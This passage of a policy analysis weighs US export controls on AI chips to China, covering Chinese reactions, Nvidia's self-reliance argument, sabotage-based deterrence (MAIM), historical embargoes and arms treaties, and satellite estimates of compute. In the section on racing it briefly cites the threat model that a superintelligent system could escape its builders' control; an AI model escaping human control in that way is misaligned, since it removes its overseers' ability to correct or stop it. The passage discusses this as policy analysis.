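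The argument also needs a premise that the list leaves out, that American developers would use the extra months for safety. President Trump has rejected this use of the lead. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, published in September 2026, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law meant to ensure that developers do use the time for safety. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the most advanced models and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this outline voluntarily, but without such a law American companies have no obligation to use a longer lead for safety.

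### Containment and cooperation at the same time

China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...", treating a businessman's blog post as White House policy. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, then published the views of three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei admits slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".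 Beijing then has a reason to read that company's essays as statements of American intent.

Rivals often compete over one thing and cooperate on another, which weakens the charge that nobody can sincerely offer cooperation and containment together. Eleven days earlier, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, another of the three researchers, had argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. In September, the White House and Beijing agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the chip controls remained in force.

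A hotline would require very little of China, since both countries could still develop whatever they like. According to Shultz, Amodei also thinks the two could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism, which neither government wants. A limit on the pace of AI development is much harder to accept because it would tend to preserve whatever lead one country has when they sign. If the chip controls stay in place whatever China agrees to, China would be accepting second place and getting no chips in return.

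Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, conclude that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently second. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to obtain a mutual slowdown. They treat the controls as a bargaining chip, whereas Amodei, in his November essay, writes of seeking coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". Holding the line is hard to reconcile with coordination on anything but minor matters unless Washington would ease the controls in exchange for verified restraint. Bargaining also requires Beijing to believe both Washington's threats and its promises, and Washington's reversals over the H20 and H200 chips have given it little reason to believe either.

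Denying a rival chips may also make cooperation politically harder. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao warns that if both sides treat every advance in AI as the other's loss, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when it is most needed. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an earlier essay by Amodei, includes the complaint that he never discusses the security dilemma and that his hostility towards China helps create the danger he fears. Amodei could correctly reply that China's effort to catch up began long before his essays, but officials who want to talk about safety may still lose influence at home when the other side is openly trying to hold their country back.

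The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that the two governments could instead help create the time together. This would remove the need for a lead, but it depends on trust that neither side has.

### Self-reliance and lost leverage

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated to Congress the main commercial argument against denying China AI chips. He argues that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that sales keep it dependent on American technology (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

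A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei. Its money pays for Huawei's next design, and its engineers write software for Huawei's chips and find their faults. After some years the chips are good enough to sell abroad. If the developer can buy from Nvidia, its programmers keep using Nvidia's software, which runs only on Nvidia's chips, so changing supplier would mean rewriting much of their work. Washington could then still cut off the supply later. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes Huang's warning against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G". Huawei became the biggest supplier of that mobile network technology, and no American firm could match it. Huang accepts that national security requires some limits on sales, so he and Amodei disagree about where to set them.

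Huang's argument holds only if Beijing lets Chinese companies stay dependent. Anthropic disputed this in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, written in 2025 when the H20 was at issue. It argued that exports would not stop the Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance and would relieve China's chip shortage in the meantime. Events since then support Anthropic, because China is turning away chips on offer and will not become dependent on them that way. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s that Washington had licensed, and EconoTimes puts these sales at under 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July 2026.

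Dependence is also an awkward form of leverage because Washington can use it only by threatening to cut off the supply. Its policy reversals have already given Chinese buyers a reason to look elsewhere, so much of the leverage that Huang wants to preserve may already be gone. That weakens the case for relaxing the controls, because if China is going to build its own industry anyway, selling it chips won't prevent that. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy*, thinks that American containment helped turn China from a fast follower into a country at the frontier. Testing that claim would require data on Chinese firms.

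Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, gives rough estimates of the compute gap under two American policies. Under the first, Chinese companies would rent compute from the big American cloud companies. Under the second, Washington would enforce its limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030, Chinese chip output grows fast |
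|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese output, strict controls leave a wider gap than rental. But Huang thinks controls would make Chinese output grow fast, so a fair test of his view compares strict controls and fast growth with rental and slow growth. The gap in 2030 is then fivefold under both policies, and in 2027 it is much wider under strict controls. On these estimates, denial has no disadvantage by 2030 even if Huang is entirely right about its effect on Chinese output. The disadvantage comes later, when China has a large chip industry that Washington cannot shut down.

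Both sides can therefore accept the same figures and differ over which years matter. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this point in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI, 2026). If AI makes little difference to national power for a decade or more, the controls have less benefit and the risk of an independent Chinese chip industry becomes more important. What Huawei can make in 2032 would matter little if the next two years are decisive.

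### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise racing itself. They assume, as the case for racing does, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would then be true.

- A rival about to lose for good has a strong reason to attack first, so the race could bring on a war between great powers.
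- A system able to overpower a great power's armed forces could probably also escape the control of the people who built it, and haste makes that more likely.
- The few officials or executives in charge of such a system would face no effective check at home, so a democracy might win the race and then stop being one.

The belief that gives states a reason to race also makes racing, and even winning, extremely dangerous. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should cooperate to prevent the race, and that in a trust dilemma cooperation serves each state's own interest.

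Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds the same tension in Amodei's September essay, which he reads as treating AI as something that may escape human control when the subject is safety, but as an obedient tool of whichever government owns it when the subject is China. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead, which chip controls are meant to produce, could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also sees a risk of conflict over Taiwan, which it blames on Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI.

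The argument works well against anyone who wants to reach superintelligence as fast as possible, but less well against Amodei, who wants a slower approach and thinks careful work can keep such systems under control. He sees the second danger as a reason to secure more time. The argument also doesn't explain what to do about a rival who refuses to stop. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A country that stopped alone would still face the risk that someone else loses control of AI.

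One answer to the risk of a race is for the rivals to stop together. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. They admit that it would give up the American lead, forgo some of AI's benefits and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and they propose to reach it in stages. Those sacrifices will seem small to someone who thinks a race would most likely end in shared disaster, but hard to justify to someone who thinks careful companies can avoid it.

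### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that states would let a rival pull ahead in AI without responding. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a government would see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to its own survival, whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. The rival would also need large data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. Each government would therefore have the motive and the means to stop the other's bid, and neither could expect its own to succeed.

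"Superintelligence Strategy" sets out a ladder of possible responses to a rival's AI project. A state would start with espionage, then move to hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model comes out worse. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally physical attacks. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that governments make this ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and make projects more transparent. It also recommends close control of AI chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

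Denying a rival chips loses some of its value if a country that tried to turn an AI lead into dominance would put its data centres at risk. A rival short of chips could still hack or bomb them. It may even be more willing to do so, because it has fewer data centres of its own to lose to retaliation.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) questions whether a government could tell in time how far a rival had got. Spies and satellites can count chips and buildings but may miss a better algorithm, so a state might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) point to the lack of a clear red line. AI improves gradually, and no particular training run is as clear a sign of a bid for dominance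 as a missile launch is of an attack.

The third problem is escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, so a government that waits for certainty will act too late. This gives governments a reason to strike early, on poor information, against a country with nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND warn in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that a regime based on sabotage could be destabilising.

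Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that governments do not need certainty, because a project with thousands of employees leaks information, and that states could draw the line at AI research that runs without human researchers. That line would be clearer than "dominance", but a rival crossing it would still be hard to detect from outside, because the automated researchers could run in an existing data centre. Rhodium Group also describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from the routine use of AI for writing code to models that build their successors alone. A government would have to decide how far along that spectrum a rival must be before an attack is justified.

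### Would a small lead be decisive?

Rhodium Group traces much of the disagreement to the factual question of whether full recursive self-improvement would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. In December 2026, the firm judged that full self-improvement of this kind was not yet possible but might be near.

Faster progress can make a lead more valuable even if it never gets longer. Suppose that capability could be measured on a single scale, and that the follower stays six months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of

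2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4.

If AI researchers cut the doubling time to two months, the same six-month lead becomes a factor of

2^(6/2) = 8,

and with a doubling time of one month it becomes 64. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, but they explain why people who expect rapid self-improvement care so much about a few months. The advantage shrinks if the follower can copy the leader's methods, or if both run short of the chips they need for experiments. A shortage of chips would also make the compute gap matter more, which helps the case for denial.

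The leader still has to turn an eightfold advantage into some kind of power before the follower catches up. Anthropic argued in *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership* (May 2026) that a state could put new AI capabilities into military use "in weeks, not years", and that Washington had a short window in which to secure its lead. Ding thinks this timeline is far too short. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communication, transport and logistics. As a recent example, he describes three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising AI agents. A whole army or economy would need far longer to adapt. Ding adds that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so models of equal quality would not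 give China equal benefits.

He also mocked the forecasts, writing in May that transformative AI is always two years away. That criticism already looks weaker a few months later, given the acceleration Amodei describes. His point about slow adoption is stronger, but it applies to some uses of AI more than others. An army has to buy drones, train crews and change its plans before AI helps it much, whereas a program that finds and exploits software flaws is useful as soon as it works. If a small lead becomes decisive anywhere, it will therefore probably be in cyberattack first. Bauschard demands that people who fear a Chinese lead specify what one side could do to the other, and cyberattack is one answer. A lead there could also undermine deterrence that relies on the threat of sabotage, since the side that was ahead might disable its rival's data centres while protecting its own.

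If a small lead in AI would be decisive, delaying China by a few years is very valuable, and any push the ban gives China to make its own chips would come too late to matter. But China would also have the strongest reason to steal, sabotage or strike before the lead took effect, so denying it chips would be most provocative when it was most useful. If AI's effects are gradual, a chip ban gains less and frightens Beijing less, more influence is lost in the long run, and there is more time to negotiate.

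Even if everyone agreed about self-improvement, other disagreements would remain. Nobody knows whether Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did. People also disagree about how bad it would be for China to lead, a factor called enmity in the race models. Amodei expects "grave danger for the United States and the world", including military domination of the democracies. Ding thinks it is a large leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian rule elsewhere, and notes that the internet did not spread democracy as its early enthusiasts had promised.

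## Evidence from earlier embargoes, arms races and arms treaties

Long before AI, states raced to build weapons, cut rivals off from vital goods and signed treaties limiting their own forces. Some claims about chip controls can be compared with this record. Political scientists have counted how often arms races end in war, and historians have studied particular embargoes and treaties in detail.

### Do arms races lead to war?

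In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 disputes between major powers in which at least one side had threatened force. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) became wars. Of the other 71, only 3 (4%) did.

Critics soon found two problems, which *A Twist of Truth* (Morrow, 1989) describes. The first was how Wallace defined an arms race. He estimated how fast each side's military spending was rising before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so that the product would be high only if both were arming quickly. But rises of 20% and 5% give the same product as two rises of 10%, so a dispute could count as an arms race even if one state did most of the arming. The second problem was that he split each dispute into pairs of countries. In 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Russia, France and Britain, which makes six pairs, so a single war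 could count up to six times in favour of the theory.

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), Paul Diehl repeated the test with linked disputes combined and a stricter definition of an arms race, which required both sides' spending to grow faster than a set rate. He found that only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up (25%) became wars, and that 10 of the 13 wars (almost 77%) had no race before them. Mike Horn used another definition in 1984 and got a result in between. Of the disputes that followed a race, 9 of 15 became wars when he looked for races over six years, and 6 of 13 when he looked over twelve.

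Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then ran the competing definitions on several sets of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant in all of them, and leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. One of her tests applied Diehl's definition to a larger set of disputes:

| Study | Wars among disputes that followed a race | Wars among other disputes |
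|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample found almost the same rate of war after an arms race, and their studies differ mainly in the number of cases. Diehl had only 12 disputes that followed a race, so his figure is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 53%, and his study could not have detected a moderate effect. Sample's larger count suggests that a dispute is about three times as likely to become a war if it follows a race, although roughly three-quarters of such disputes ended without war.

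That does not show that the race caused the war. Two countries that claim the same province will probably arm against each other and may then fight over it, and a treaty that stopped the arming would leave the claim in place. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Morrow adds that Wallace's method misses every race that never led to a serious dispute. The figures therefore show how likely a dispute is to escalate once it has begun, but not how often races start disputes.

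The risk of war may also depend on the kind of race. In a 1958 essay, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted in *End of the Arms Race* (1987), Samuel Huntington argued that races in numbers are more likely to end in war than races in new technology, because building more of the same weapon becomes an ever greater expense, while an invention lets both sides start again. AI competition has elements of both, since laboratories look for better methods and also buy hundreds of thousands of chips.

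All these studies measure military budgets, but private companies do most of the spending on AI. The studies also count wars, whereas the race models are mainly about accidents. At most, the studies suggest that a crisis over Taiwan would probably be more dangerous if Washington and Beijing were already racing when it broke out.

### The oil embargo of 1941

People who think chip controls could lead to war usually point to Japan. "Chips is like oil back then," the investor Ray Dalio said in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported.

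Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, and its army had wanted to end such dependence for twenty years. In ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart explains that Japanese officers who studied Germany's defeat in the First World War concluded that it had lost because it relied on imports that the British navy could block. They wanted an empire that contained everything Japan needed. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and went to war with the rest of China in 1937, but the war in China used up the materials Japan was short of.

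The United States tightened its controls in stages. In December 1939 it banned the export of plans, plants and technical information for making high-quality aviation fuel, and it called American oil engineers home from Japan. Lehmann (2009) argues in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer* that this ruined Japan's attempt to make oil from coal. According to a postwar American survey, Japan's synthetic-oil programme took more from its war effort than it contributed. Japan could still import American crude and fuel oil, but shipments fell from 21.2 million barrels in 1938 to 11.5 million in 1940.

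In late July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could threaten the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt froze Japanese funds and ordered officials to revoke all existing licences for oil exports to Japan. Buyers could apply for new ones, but the officials had instructions to do nothing for "a week or so", and the delay became permanent. After 5 August no oil left the United States or the Dutch East Indies for Japan. On 26 November Washington told Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and much of Southeast Asia in early December.

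Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, built a general theory around cases like this one. Liberals tend to think that trade makes war too costly, and realists that it makes states vulnerable. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, sums up Copeland's answer: the effect depends on what a state expects of future trade, and on whether it expects to benefit or to become vulnerable. In one of Copeland's examples a country produces 100 without trade and 110 with it. If it comes to rely on trade and then loses it, production falls to 85, because the economy has specialised. Let p be the chance that trade continues. Peace is then worth

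110p + 85(1 − p).

Suppose war would leave the country with 95 on average. Peace is then worth more than war if p is above 40%, and less if p is below it. Trade today is the same in both cases, so a government can be buying as much as ever and still be close to war. On this theory, Washington's repeated reversals over the H20 and H200 matter more than how many chips China imports in any one year.

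Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and found support in most of them. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of his book, raises several objections. Benjamin Fordham points out that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the years leading up to them, and left out rivals that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. A theory tested that way can look strong even if many states expect to lose trade and stay peaceful. Patrick Shea asks why Japan, if it was acting on its expectations, did not attack before the oil stopped. Japan did move into southern Indochina first, which partly answers his question. He also notes that an economy can adapt after a cut-off and climb from 85 back towards 100. This is a serious objection for chips, because China is trying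 to adapt.

Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, a study for the US Army War College, treats Japanese aggression as the root cause of the war and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. But he also holds that the embargo provoked Japan instead of deterring it, because Japan's leaders had to choose between economic ruin and giving up their empire, and they believed their position would worsen if they waited. Lehmann stresses that Roosevelt acted only once it was clear that Japan would move south, and that Japan went on negotiating for four months afterwards. Together, the two accounts suggest that the embargo strongly affected when Japan attacked the United States but had very little to do with why it was conquering its neighbours. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that a strong state may try to hold back a weaker one's growth,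 and that the weaker state may prefer war even if it is rising. If so, China might not wait just because its position is improving.

Historians also disagree about what Roosevelt intended. Some think he wanted to draw Japan away from the Soviet Union, and Lehmann thinks he meant to run down Japan's reserves while American forces prepared. Others think hawkish officials turned his freeze into a total embargo. If they are right, a licensing system can become much harsher than the head of government planned, and that could happen with chips as well. Washington also had a confidence that is familiar today. According to Barnhart, the State Department believed that Japan would never risk a war that would ruin it.

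Chips differ from oil in ways that undermine the comparison with Japan. Japan's ships and aircraft burned their fuel, so every month of waiting made Japan weaker, whereas a chip already in a data centre goes on working for years. Japan lost most of its oil supply within weeks, but China still makes its own chips and can buy or rent some American ones. Japan could also replace lost oil by seizing oilfields, which produce oil for whoever holds them. A captured TSMC factory would soon need parts, software and servicing from the countries that had just become China's enemies. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) therefore calls the island's chip industry a weak incentive for an invasion. A closer modern equivalent to the oil embargo would be a blockade of China's oil imports through the Strait of Malacca. *Desperate Measures* (2020) notes that some American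 strategists recommend such a blockade in the event of war.

The comparison with Japan becomes stronger if leaders in Beijing come to see the closing window that Bauschard warned about, since Japan's leaders also thought they had to act before it was too late.

### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years, and no war followed. They coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris that no treaty had established. Its members included most of NATO, Japan and later Australia. The members kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods, and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Any member could veto an exception to the controls.

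The Soviet Union responded mainly by copying and stealing. In the late 1960s its planners set aside several of their own computer designs to copy IBM's System/360. In the early 1980s Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, told French intelligence about the KGB section that collected Western technology. Companies in member countries also broke the rules. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines and controllers that could shape quieter submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for the quieter Soviet submarines of the 1980s, but some analysts replied that the Soviet navy had begun to quiet its submarines before the machines arrived.

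Copying IBM's computers kept the Soviet Union behind, because by the time Soviet factories could produce one generation, IBM was selling the next. It is hard to say how much CoCom added to that lag. Soviet planners rewarded managers for meeting output targets, which gave managers little reason to try anything new, so Soviet computing would probably have fallen behind even without an embargo. It is equally hard to blame CoCom for the arms race, which was well under way when the controls began.

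While CoCom was restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and long-range missiles in 1972 and to abolish a whole class of missiles in 1987. Export controls therefore did not rule out mutual restraint, even between enemies. But the treaties covered weapons in which the two sides were roughly equal, while CoCom covered technologies in which the Soviet Union was behind. With AI, export controls and any agreed limits would apply to the same technology, so the Cold War precedent is less encouraging than it first seems.

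CoCom's members also disagreed among themselves. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by forbidding European companies to supply equipment that used American technology, much as the foreign direct product rule does now. The British and French governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration lifted the ban within five months.

Today's controls depend on fewer governments than CoCom did, which makes them easier to maintain, but their target is much more capable. The Soviet Union exported hardly any electronics, whereas China is a leading exporter, and a Chinese chip maker can fund its next design from ordinary sales to phone makers and cloud companies. CoCom is therefore poor evidence that denying China technology would keep it behind for as long as the Soviet Union was.

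### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

Goldstein and Salib, discussed in the previous section, concluded that China would never accept a deal that kept it permanently second, but Japan once accepted second place for about fourteen years.

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could hardly afford. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget. In the Washington treaty the three powers, with France and Italy, agreed to scrap many ships, to stop building battleships for ten years with a few exceptions, and to keep within these totals:

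| Country | Battleship tonnage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Japanese admirals had asked for 70% of the American total and got 60%. The difference mattered to them because they believed a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would have been about 1.43 times as large as Japan's at 70%, just too small, but was about 1.67 times as large at 60%. The American negotiators knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%, because American codebreakers were reading its telegrams.

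In return, the United States promised Japan that it would not build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain promised the same for Hong Kong. These promises made it harder for either fleet to fight near Japan, so Japan could more easily accept the lower number.

The race then moved to other ships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could build, so navies started building cruisers up to the permitted size. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this, but the London treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than their governments declared, and no inspector had the right to go aboard and check.

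The London treaty caused a political crisis in Japan. Naval officers and nationalists accused Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi of betraying the country. One nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the following year. Fordham suggests that assassinations in this period helped produce the uncompromising group of leaders who chose war in 1941. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

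Historians still argue about whether the treaty did any good. Its defenders credit it with preventing a battleship race for well over a decade and saving a lot of money. Its critics say the money was running out anyway, and that the unequal ratio gave Japanese militarists a grievance they could use for years. Both could be right. The treaty limited the ships it covered but did not address the quarrel over China, which grew worse.

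Limits on AI would probably meet the same problem as the limits on battleships. If governments capped the compute a laboratory may use to train a model, the laboratory would work harder on whatever the cap left out, such as better algorithms or more compute for running the finished model. Algorithms would also be harder to inspect than ships, which took years to build and which a foreign attaché could see in the dock.

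### Nuclear weapons

The United States first tried to keep the bomb to itself. In 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to develop the first bombs. American intelligence thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. The American monopoly had lasted four years, about half as long as expected. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

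The Soviet effort to catch up also shows how haste can lead to neglect of safety. At the Mayak plant in the Urals, which made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, managers poured highly radioactive waste into the Techa river, where villagers drew their water. In 1957 a waste tank exploded after its cooling failed, and the fallout contaminated a large area. This case fits the race models better than any of the wars does, because the danger came from a laggard that neglected precautions to go faster. It illustrates the mechanism, but a slower Soviet programme might have been careless too, so it is unclear how much of the harm was due to haste.

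In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. Moscow wanted to ban the weapons first and begin inspections later, which would have required the United States to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was doing. The plan had failed by the end of the year.

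Some historians blame the Baruch Plan's failure on Baruch's insistence on removing the veto. Others think that Stalin, who had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, would have refused any plan that left him without one. If they are right, better drafting would not have saved the plan, and the same may be true of an AI agreement if either government has already decided that it must have the most powerful systems.

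Smaller agreements proved easier to reach. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. It gave their leaders a quick way to explain their actions, and they first made serious use of it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. But it did not limit weapons, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s. People have compared the AI incident channel of 2026 to the hotline, and it too does not limit the pace of development.

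Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection of their nuclear material. In exchange they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, yet only nine have it now. The treaty is probably part of the reason, though American alliances and pressure also persuaded countries such as South Korea to abandon their weapons programmes.

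In 1974 India, which had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common limits for sales of sensitive equipment. Many developing countries saw it as a cartel that withheld the peaceful technology the treaty had promised them. The controls slowed several programmes but did not stop Pakistan, which built its bomb with centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts that his agents bought from European firms.

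The history of nuclear controls is the best support for combining denial with an agreement. Most countries resented supplier controls but accepted them as part of a bargain that also gave them something, but the chip controls are not part of such a bargain. Nuclear technology was also easier to single out, because few businesses need enriched uranium, while almost any business may want AI. And the treaty mostly restrained countries that did not have the bomb. The two leading nuclear powers limited their own arsenals only after both had enough weapons to destroy each other, which is a bad precedent for stopping an AI race before it becomes dangerous.

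### How much the history can support

The four cases come from only two rivalries. The naval treaty and the oil embargo were both part of the rivalry between the United States and Japan, and some of the anger over the treaty contributed to the embargo. CoCom and most of the nuclear agreements were part of the Cold War. Treating the cases as four separate tests would repeat Wallace's mistake of counting one war several times.

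These cases are also famous ones, chosen because something important happened. Governments have refused to sell each other sensitive goods on many other occasions that historians have barely studied, and most of those refusals presumably led to complaints at most. The famous cases therefore can't be used to estimate the probability that chip controls will end in war. Fordham doubts Copeland's count for the same reason.

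A single case can still disprove a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. The CoCom embargo shows that denying technology to a great power need not lead to war, and Japan's decision to go to war with the United States in 1941 shows that a much weaker country does not always back down.

Two rivalries are too few to establish why one embargo ended in war and the other did not. One possible explanation is that Japan suddenly lost nearly all of its supply of something it could not do without, and could seize a substitute by force, whereas the Soviet Union lost access to goods it had never depended on. If that difference was decisive, gradual and partial controls on chips are much safer than a sudden cut-off. Another possible explanation is that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons for almost the whole period, which made war unthinkable for both sides.

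## Chips, computing power and models: what the measurements show

In the race models, the lead is a single number. Researchers who try to measure it look at how much compute each country has and how good its best AI models are. Since the first chip controls in 2022, these two measures have given very different results. The United States has several times as much compute as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months.

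### One Chinese data centre, seen from space

Chinese companies publish little about their AI data centres, so outsiders have to estimate. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They wrote *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models. They made the estimate in four steps.

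1. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling units outside a building show roughly how much power the machines inside can draw. Cottier and Bye left out one zone of the campus because it had few cooling towers. The remaining four buildings had room for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
2. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower, or the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in a satellite image. Three of the four buildings were running.
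3. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. They converted the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They are 90% confident that the true figure for Horinger is between 36,000 and 141,000, or between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if their figure for Colossus 2 is right. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which follows the campus building by building, projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

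Comparing each country's largest site indicates how big a single training run could be, but it doesn't measure national capacity. The gap is much smaller when measured by the total power capacity of data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and puts the country's total at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. But these totals include data centres that do ordinary computing, and Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. Published estimates of China's capacity also differ by a factor of 15, according to the same article.

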